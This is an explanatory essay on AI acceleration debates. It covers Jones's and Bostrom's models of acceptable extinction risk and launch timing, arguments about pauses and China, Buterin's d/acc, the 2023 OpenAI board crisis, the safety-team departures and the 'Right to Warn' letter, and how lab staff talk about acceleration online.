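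Jones's second model adds medicine. AI now carries a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt it, and afterwards it may lower the death rate as well as raise growth. Call total welfare *U*. The largest risk worth taking is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones compares AI that raises growth to 10% with AI that makes consumption infinite at once, and works out each case with and without a halving of the death rate. The largest acceptable risks are:

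| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With gamma at 2, infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7%, while fast growth and a halved death rate together justify 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units" because both affect how long people live, so the value of extra years falls more slowly than the value of extra wealth. He also says that most economic research favours values of gamma above 1. If he is right, accelerationists should talk less about abundance and more about medicine. They would also need to show that AI will lengthen lives, because otherwise the acceptable risk is small.

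One of Jones's results seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 paper, because it appears to make concern for future people a reason to accept a greater risk to their existence. With infinite consumption and gamma at 2, giving much more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI lowers the death rate. If AI doesn't lower the death rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%.

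Jones compares using AI with never using it. In his model, if a society refuses AI, every later generation has shorter lives. If the society could instead wait ten years and then have safer AI, those generations would live longer anyway and would have very little reason to want the gamble. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until further work can no longer lower the risk. Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing, and said that the corrected version favoured a pause in some cases.

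### Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch

Bostrom (2026) returns to the person-affecting view he first raised in 2003. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom argues that this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which people who want to stop AI often use. A roulette player would be safe if he put the gun down, but humanity isn't safe without AI, because about 170,000 people die every day.

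His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching raises a person's expected lifespan if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. The answer relies heavily on rejuvenation. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

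Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. If *t* is the launch date in years from now, a person's expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate before launch and *m₁* the rate after a successful one. The risk of extinction starts at *p₀* and shrinks at rate *r* as safety work continues. The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the long life that follows. The best launch date is

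t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this gives zero or less. Some of Bostrom's results are:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
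| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety work is very slow, waiting gains little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. (One published entry outside this selection, 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, looks like a slip, since the formula gives about 31.)

The formula also implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, that threshold is about a 19% chance of extinction. This figure depends on a simplification in which Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. Applied to 8.2 billion people, that rate would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number.

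The real death rate is about 0.76% a year. With that figure in the same formula, people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 6%, and the eight-month wait in the table becomes about eleven years. That is slightly too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but even at a death rate of 1% the wait would be more than eight years. Bostrom's method therefore supports longer delays than the ones he published.

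He tests other assumptions. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, and someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should wait 29 years instead of launching now. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life before it, the waits get shorter again. Most people would refuse a coin toss between a doubled lifespan and immediate death, and allowing for this caution lengthens the waits modestly.

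Bostrom also expects safety research to go much faster once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down as they run out of easy problems. He therefore prefers a pause after a lab has built the system but before deploying it widely, when he thinks a few months or years would do more good than the same time spent waiting earlier. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An accelerationist can agree with the first half, but the second requires a company to hold back a finished and very valuable product while its competitors catch up.

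Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the preface to the version he posted online, he says he had also meant to analyse the interests of future generations but left this for later work that "might never get done". Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who admires much of Bostrom's earlier work, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He fears politicians will take the paper literally.

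Bostrom and Jones treat a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. The two are equivalent for someone who cares only about his own survival, but most people also care whether their children and their country survive. By the same arithmetic, a government could slightly raise its citizens' expected lifespan by killing 97% of them to give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years. Nobody should accept this, so expected lifespan can't be all that matters. Jones mentions that many people would judge the two kinds of risk differently, and that allowing for this could lower the risk they should accept.

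### Whether cures need the most powerful AI

Andreessen wrote about slowing AI in general, but his opponents mostly want to slow the largest general-purpose models. In its commentary on the manifesto, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can help chemists find drugs without being able to write computer viruses or run a company. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) would prioritize such tools over autonomous agents. These economists doubt the value of endless growth, but a supporter of growth could make the same choice for safety reasons.

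Accelerationists can reply that narrow tools will not cure ageing. If the remaining problems in biology require a system that can read every paper, design experiments and find what human researchers have missed, general AI might save many more people than narrow tools would. Nobody knows how many more. The break-even calculation should include only the deaths that frontier AI would prevent and narrower AI would not. If those are 5% of all deaths, a year's delay means 3.1 million more deaths, and it breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.04 percentage points.

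Some of the delay in getting new treatments to patients has nothing to do with AI. A drug has to go through human trials, which are slow because bodies take time to respond, and then reach clinics all over the world. For this reason, Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly. Someone who wants to save lives soon could also press for faster trials or cheaper distribution of existing medicines, neither of which carries a risk of extinction.

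### Whether waiting makes AI safer

A pause is only worthwhile if people use the time well. In the first case above, the reduction in risk needed for a year's delay to break even is less than a hundredth of a 50% risk, about a twenty-fifth of a 10% risk and more than a third of a 1% risk. Optimists about AI should therefore be hard to persuade to pause, since they think there is little danger to remove, while pessimists need to expect only a little progress on reducing the risk each year.

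But Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail to deliver even that. Governments might impose it too early, before researchers have anything useful to study, and then have trouble persuading people to accept another. Work could move to a military programme or a less careful country. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

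These are good reasons to plan a pause carefully, but several of them concern bad rules or early pauses and don't apply to a company that spends six months testing a finished model before releasing it. Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive when the company has a lead, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. When he wrote, the leading labs were only a few months apart, so any such pause would have been short.

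### The China argument

Andreessen ended his June 2023 essay with the danger he took most seriously, that China would dominate AI and use it for authoritarian control at home and abroad. He proposed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." The general argument is that our rival will not slow down if we do, and that the result will be worse if the rival builds the technology first. On this argument, slowing down makes the world worse even if the technology is dangerous. The rival can be another country or another company, and lab leaders have used the argument about each other.

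The argument for building powerful AI before China does is strongest if the main danger is misuse. Most people who dislike China's government would rather it didn't have the most powerful surveillance tools or weapons. The argument is much weaker if the main danger is that nobody can control the system, because an uncontrollable AI would kill Americans wherever it was built. A race makes that danger worse by leaving each side less time for testing. Chinese officials can also make the same argument about America, and if both governments accept it, neither will look for an agreement.

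It also fits badly with the argument about lives lost. If China will build advanced AI anyway, the cures will arrive at about the same time whether or not America pauses, so an American pause would cause few deaths. A pause would delay the cures by years only if nobody else were close behind, and then America would be in little danger of losing a race. An accelerationist can reconcile the two arguments by claiming that China would build the AI but keep its benefits to itself. This might happen, though a government that had cured cancer would have strong commercial and diplomatic reasons to sell the treatment abroad.

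As a limited alternative, Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level as they approached a dangerous system, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors would verify that their biggest data centres were idle. This would be less risky than a permanent treaty, though each side would still have to trust the inspections. "China won't stop" is a guess about what China would do without such an offer, and American restraint as part of a mutual pause would differ from a unilateral one.

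### Who agreed to the operation?

The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy decides for himself whether to have the operation. With superintelligence, a few companies would decide to take the risk for everybody, including healthy 20-year-olds who would rather wait and people who have never heard of these companies. The companies' owners and staff would also gain profits and glory that other people wouldn't share.

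Accelerationists can fairly answer that nobody asked the dying whether they agreed to a delay either. A comfortable 35-year-old professor who calls for a 20-year pause is also deciding for 80-year-olds who will not live to see its end. Bostrom argues that old, ill or poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, and Jones finds that poor people have more reason to gamble for higher living standards.

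This shows that either choice imposes something on people who don't want it, but not that AI companies are entitled to make it. Societies normally settle such questions through governments that people can vote out, and doctors may not operate on a patient without consent just because the operation is likely to help. Many accelerationists trust governments less than they trust companies, but they would have to explain why a 25-year-old in Kenya, who can't vote in American elections and owns no shares in a lab, should trust either. Asking everyone on Earth is impractical, but the people who want to go fastest sometimes speak for the old and the poor and have done little to find out what they would choose.

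### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a middle position in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does great harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it could replace humans as the most capable beings on the planet, and he put the chance that it would kill everyone at about 10%. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised, democratic and differential.

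Buterin argues that people should choose which technologies to speed up, because some make it easier to attack and others make it easier to defend. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to conquer and so have helped its people stay free and govern themselves locally. Technology can have a similar effect. Better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and early detection of new viruses would make a man-made plague less dangerous, whoever tried to start one. Software that mathematicians have proved free of certain flaws would be harder to hack. None of these requires a central authority that watches everyone, which Buterin fears about as much as the founders of e/acc do.

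Unlike e/acc supporters, Buterin doesn't expect the market to supply enough defence by itself. A company can sell a powerful AI model to millions of customers, but clean air in a railway station protects everyone who passes through, including people who haven't paid. Private investors therefore have less reason to fund it. He wants governments, charities and rich technologists to put money into defensive technology.

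His proposal also weakens the case against delay, because vaccines and air filters save lives without adding to the risk from AI, and fewer people would then die during a wait for safer AI. In Bostrom's model, a large fall in the death rate before superintelligence arrives can justify a much longer wait. Someone who believes that 31 million lives a year are at stake can therefore try to save lives through measures like these as well as by building superintelligence sooner.

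The weakness of d/acc is that many inventions help both attackers and defenders. Biologists need to understand how a virus spreads to stop it, but the same knowledge could help someone spread it. An AI that finds flaws in software can likewise be used to fix them or exploit them. D/acc also offers limited help against a superintelligent attacker, which might find a way around any defence people had devised. Buterin seems to have recognised this. In January 2025 he suggested making AI users, deployers and developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause. If this wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless international bodies renewed their permission every week. This is a drastic proposal from a self-described techno-optimist, and few members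 of e/acc would want anyone to have such power.

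## The OpenAI board crisis and the safety departures, 2023–2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and reinstated him within five days. Most of the evidence since then points to a quarrel over honesty and control, though many people in the industry saw it as a battle between accelerationists and effective altruists, and thought the accelerationists had won. The disputes of 2024, when many of OpenAI's safety researchers left, were more clearly about speed.

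### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit's directors stayed in charge of the whole company. Their duty was to make sure artificial general intelligence benefits all humanity, and the independent directors held no shares. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

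On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman. In a statement published that day (OpenAI, 2023), they said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit hours later. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and tried to bring both men back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him.

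On Monday about 500 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. The number passed 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put it at 747 of 770 employees by the end of the day. Sutskever had changed sides and was threatening to quit too, as Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). On Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him on the new board.

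### Accelerationists against effective altruists

The board still hadn't explained its decision to remove Sam Altman, and rumours spread. Even Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Artificial Ignorance's *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* describes one of the most prominent rumours, which held that directors devoted to safety would rather destroy OpenAI than let it keep selling ChatGPT, and that employees excited about the products rebelled against them.

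Some facts supported this version. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, an effective altruist organisation, and Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre supported by an effective altruist funder. The employees' letter, quoted in part in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, accused the board of saying that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." Sutskever later testified that Toner had said something like this. He also recalled that the board had briefly discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. That discussion fits the rumour, though directors whose company was collapsing might have contacted a competent rival for more ordinary reasons.

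Accelerationists gave the same account of the crisis but reversed who was at fault. Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that a young AI entrepreneur called the firing "the doomer terrorist opening salvo" eight hours after it happened. Marc Andreessen tweeted "E/Acc!" and Guillaume Verdon wrote that no one would ever trust doomers again.

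The Free Press went furthest, reporting in December 2023 that almost all the employees who had threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset" and concluding that "the e/accs are in control." The claim about the employees rests on one unnamed source. Julia Steinberg, who wrote the article, doesn't say whether this person worked at OpenAI or how anyone could know the opinions of more than 700 people. She also counts 770 signatories, about the size of the whole staff. A self-described accelerationist added that Altman had filtered out people who were "not aligned with him", but a boss can do that to secure loyalty, whatever anyone's philosophy.

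OpenAI had some e/acc sympathisers. One employee, Will DePue, designed the movement's logo. Altman tweeted "you cannot outaccelerate me" in 2022, and told an interviewer after the crisis, "You gotta deploy." But the tweet reads as a boast in the movement's slang, and The Free Press concedes that he doesn't call himself e/acc. He also spent much of 2023 travelling the world to warn politicians that AI could be an existential danger.

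In the popular story, the directors fired Altman to slow AI down, and the staff brought him back to speed it up. The evidence for each claim is different.

### Why the board fired Altman

If the directors had removed Altman to slow AI down, they would probably have chosen a cautious successor and admitted their reason later, once they had nothing to lose. Their first choice was Murati, who had led the development of ChatGPT, and their statement praised her for running the company's research, product and safety work. Shear was more cautious, having said two months earlier that AI development should go much more slowly. But the board chose him only after Murati had sided with Altman, and he soon announced that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

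Toner gave her fullest account in a May 2024 interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had several times misinformed them about the company's safety procedures. By her account, he lied to other directors in October 2023 to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. She said two executives told the directors that month that they couldn't trust him, accused him of "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots.

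More testimony came out in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Newsday (2026) reported, and Sutskever confirmed writing the board a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the court there had been misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", as Wang reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

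These accounts are less independent than they look, because Sutskever has admitted that most of his screenshots and several of his stories came from Murati, and that he hadn't checked them. The former directors also have reputations to defend. But none of them is reported as saying that Altman was building AI too fast, although that claim would have been useful to Musk's lawyers.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or "the pace of development". It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." OpenAI released only this summary, and Toner and McCauley complained that neither staff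 nor the public could read the full report. The summary is not a reliable basis for judging whether Altman was honest. But the company and its harshest critics agree that the firing was not about speed, which makes the popular story hard to believe.

Safety still mattered to the directors, because they couldn't judge whether a product was safe to release if the chief executive gave them false information about the tests. But a person familiar with their thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in their decision. They mainly feared that Altman was concentrating power and escaping supervision, which could also worry someone who wanted AI as soon as possible.

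### Why the staff wanted him back

In their letter, the employees praised OpenAI's work on safety, complained that the board had never given written evidence for its accusations, and called the directors incompetent. They didn't ask for faster development or fewer precautions, though a staff of accelerationists would presumably have said something about speed.

Safety-minded staff also signed the letter, including Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran a large safety research team together. Leike also publicly told the board to resign. By Monday night only 23 employees had not signed. If OpenAI had more than 23 safety-minded employees, at least some of them must have wanted Altman back, or at least been willing to say so.

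Money better explains why employees signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Before the firing, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that, a day after the firing, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the deal to collapse or the price to fall. Anyone with shares to sell therefore had a reason to sign, whatever they thought about the future of AI. The sale eventually went ahead at the same valuation, according to Trusted Insight (2024).

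The threat to leave may have been partly a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which summarises a Business Insider report, describes staff who found Microsoft bureaucratic and didn't want to lose their payout. Employees who cared most about building AI quickly would have had less reason to object to moving to Microsoft, which owned the data centres OpenAI depended on.

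Many employees also seem to have been loyal to Altman or to each other. Several posted the same sentence on Twitter, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Toner said fear was also a motive. According to her, staff heard that they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company, and some who had bad experiences with him were afraid of retaliation if they didn't support him. This explanation is convenient for Toner, because otherwise she has to accept that nearly everyone at the company rejected her decision. Taylor replied that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. But not signing a letter is conspicuous once most of your colleagues have signed it, so the last few hundred signatures are weaker evidence of what employees wanted than the first few hundred.

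Loyalty, money and fear would all have led safety-minded employees to sign the employee letter. Some of them fell out with Altman afterwards, Leike within six months. The letter can't show how much each motive mattered, and it is almost useless for estimating how many employees were accelerationists.

The outcome helped people who wanted faster AI development, whatever the signatories intended. After the directors tried to use their power over the chief executive, all but one lost their seats. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that competitive pressure would shape AI from then on and that ideologies "don't really matter that much".

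### The Superalignment team and its share of the chips

In July 2023 OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Safety researchers need to train and test large models of their own, and the chips they are using can't also train the next product or answer customers' questions. OpenAI's management decided how to divide the chips among these uses. The board had the power to dismiss the chief executive but did not allocate computing power itself.

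The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more. If its total supply doubled every year, the promised chips would fall from 20% of the total to 10% by mid-2024 and 5% by mid-2025. OpenAI also planned to provide them over four years. A researcher could have expected a fifth of the chips at once, while a manager could have thought it enough to provide them gradually.

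Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on Twitter that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. A few days later the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received its promised share of computing power and that management had repeatedly turned down its requests.

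Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. He and Brockman then published a longer statement saying that OpenAI had helped alert the world to the risks of AI and would delay releases if models didn't meet its safety standards in time. They gave no figures for the team's computing power, so outsiders couldn't check either side's account.

Leike joined Anthropic later that month. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment research, followed in August but denied that OpenAI had failed to support the work. "Company leaders have been very committed to investing in this area," he wrote in a note quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman might be one of the last original founders remaining* (2024). Schulman may just have been polite to former colleagues, and he took charge of alignment after the public row, when management had good reason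 to be generous. But he and Leike may also have been talking about different kinds of research. Some alignment work makes today's chatbots follow instructions better, which helps sell them. The Superalignment team worked on systems that didn't exist yet, and its research would have been easier to cut.

Some people left for reasons other than protest. Sutskever said only that he had a personally meaningful project, which turned out to be a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. He later testified that he had left because he had a big new vision. Campbell left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI told her it was dissolving her AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. She could look for another job at the company but didn't see one that would let her do the same work.

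In 2026, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell under cross-examination whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." OpenAI's leaders have always disagreed. They believe the company can make advanced AI safe only if it is among the first to build it, and that it needs products and investors to pay for the chips. On that view, chips used for ChatGPT serve the mission too. Campbell's answer implies that a non-profit could have done useful work with far fewer chips and less pressure to sell products.

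### Who decides when a model is ready

Management also set the release dates. Toner complained that the directors couldn't object to ChatGPT's launch because they hadn't heard about it beforehand. At the trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Sutskever had made the same allegation in his memo, but he testified that he had heard it from Murati and didn't know whether the review had taken place.

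In December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's return, OpenAI adopted a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework. Employees would test new models for dangerous abilities, and an advisory group would make recommendations. Management would then decide whether to release the model, and the board could reverse the decision. The framework's first big test was GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, the same week that Sutskever and Leike resigned. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

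The company calls its general defence of early releases iterative deployment. It argues that society adapts better to a series of gradually improving models than to one very powerful model that arrives without warning, and that engineers learn about a system's faults when real people use it. This resembles bayeslord's argument for spreading AI gradually so that defenders can prepare. The company's argument is a good reason not to keep models secret for years, but it hardly explains why a particular model must come out in May rather than July.

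OpenAI's board set up a safety committee that included Altman at the end of May 2024. He left it in September, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. This partly met the critics' demands, because somebody other than management could now stop a launch. But the committee's members were also directors of the company, and the board that appointed them had already expressed full confidence in Altman.

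### The "Right to Warn" letter

Employees who disagreed with a decision about chips or release dates could complain to management or leave, but until May 2024 leaving didn't make it much easier to speak. That month the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, though Transformer noted reports that executives had known about the restrictive documents. He also said OpenAI had never taken any shares away. The company released former employees from the promise.

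On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI, including four who still worked there, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have financial reasons to keep it to themselves. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

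They asked companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support a culture in which current and former employees can criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not punish people who go public after other ways of raising a concern have failed.

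They did not ask anyone to slow down. An accelerationist who was confident that the technology was safe could have signed without contradiction, and might have welcomed a chance to show that fears of catastrophe were wrong.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems, and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous hotline, which the board had announced in March along with the WilmerHale findings. The internal hotline met only part of the second request, since the signatories also wanted to reach regulators and independent experts.

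Eleven people are a small fraction of everyone who had worked at OpenAI. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, most employees seemed content under the new board, and jobs there were still highly sought after. But until May 2024, former employees who spoke out risked losing shares that could be worth more than everything else they owned, so their silence before then is weak evidence that they were content.

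## How lab staff talk about acceleration online

Leike's complaint about "shiny products" and the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people" both appeared on Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X the next year. AI researchers had gathered there before the purchase, so many of the people racing to build AI already followed one another when ChatGPT came out a month after it. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) compares the site to a "live group chat". QOSHE's *How Elon Musk's X Shapes the AI Boom* (2026) reports that influencers pick apart new papers there, chief executives feud, and people make start-up deals in private messages. Musk's xAI has since bought X, so OpenAI and Anthropic employees now hold these conversations on a competitor's platform.

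Outsiders read the posts for clues about what lab staff believe, but the posts are hard to interpret because enthusiasts and worried researchers use many of the same words, often as jokes.

### Labels and insults

The New Atlantis records that when Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022, he called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and several of the first people to reply asked what it was. By September 2023, users were adding the tag to their profiles, according to The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost*. Some were famous investors, but Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, found that many more were ordinary users, who perhaps hoped to associate themselves with people like Andreessen. She also found at least seven variants of the label; one Twitter user called such labels "pronouns for tech people".

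Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared putting "e/acc" after your name to naming your university in your profile. It links the user to something other people admire, and e/acc also supplied a common enemy. But the tag reveals little about what the user believes, because people mean different things by it. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told Dodds that e/acc meant using the gains from progress to fix the harm progress does. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, told her that it followed from the "thermodynamic will of the universe".

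Accelerationists online insult their opponents as "doomers" and "decels". "Decel" is short for decelerationist and echoes "incel", a term for men who resent women for not sleeping with them. "Safetycel", for someone who wants safety to come first, makes the echo plainer. Roose writes in *The Automation Race* that shared scorn for decels and doomers helped hold the early movement together. The best-documented users of these words are e/acc's founders, investors and fans, few of whom worked at a frontier lab. For example, those who blamed "doomers" on Twitter during the OpenAI crisis included an entrepreneur, a Musk fan account and Verdon.

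Worried researchers write "p(doom)" for the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Dodds reports that many developers raised their estimates after seeing ChatGPT. Someone who posts a p(doom) of 10% is making a forecast, and may still work on making models more capable. A simple search for "doom" would return both these forecasts and insults.

### "Accelerate" and "feel the AGI"

In November 2023, a few hours after OpenAI's developer event in San Francisco, hundreds of people danced at a nightclub a few blocks away under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". Verdon's company, Extropic, co-sponsored the party. Roose also saw a diagram of a neural network with the words "Come and Take It", a slogan from the Texas Revolution that American gun owners have adopted. The party was called "Keep AI Open" because e/acc supporters wanted developers to publish AI software freely instead of leaving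 it in the hands of large companies. OpenAI does not publish its best models, so "accelerate" was partly a demand aimed at the leading lab.

Altman replied "you cannot outaccelerate me" to one of Jezos's tweets, and Roose treats the reply as a joke. Altman could have written it without agreeing with Jezos about open software.

The phrase "Feel the AGI" came from inside OpenAI. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that Ilya Sutskever had led employees in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party, and that staff had made it into a reaction emoji for internal chat. On X, people now often say it when a new model impresses them. Sutskever seems to have meant it more solemnly. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) report in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* that in the summer of 2023 he was telling staff they would need protection once they had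 built artificial general intelligence.

In *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, Al-Sibai quotes him as adding that it would be "optional whether you want to get into the bunker". That sounds like a joke, but Hetzner and Ivanova report that he believed his researchers needed protecting, so he may have been joking about something he really feared. A few months before he voted to dismiss Altman, anyone who had heard only the chant might have mistaken him for an accelerationist.

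Musk started another slogan that month when he tweeted, "Something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam. What was it?" The question "What did Ilya see?" soon went viral, and many people concluded that Sutskever had seen a danger that others had missed, according to Manning's *What did Ilya see?*. The question could serve as a warning, or as free advertising for a company that supposedly had something astonishing in its lab. Sutskever's later testimony was mostly about whether Altman told the truth, so the question probably had a false premise.

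People also post pictures that make fun of catastrophe. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) mentions the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Cartoons show it wearing a smiley-face mask to suggest that a chatbot's friendly manner hides something alien. A researcher who shares the cartoon could be warning people about such systems or enjoying the thought of having built one.

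### Hints about unreleased models

In August 2024 Altman posted a photograph of strawberries growing in a pot and wrote that he loved summer in the garden. Journalists had already reported that OpenAI was working on a project called Strawberry. In September the company released the result, o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering.

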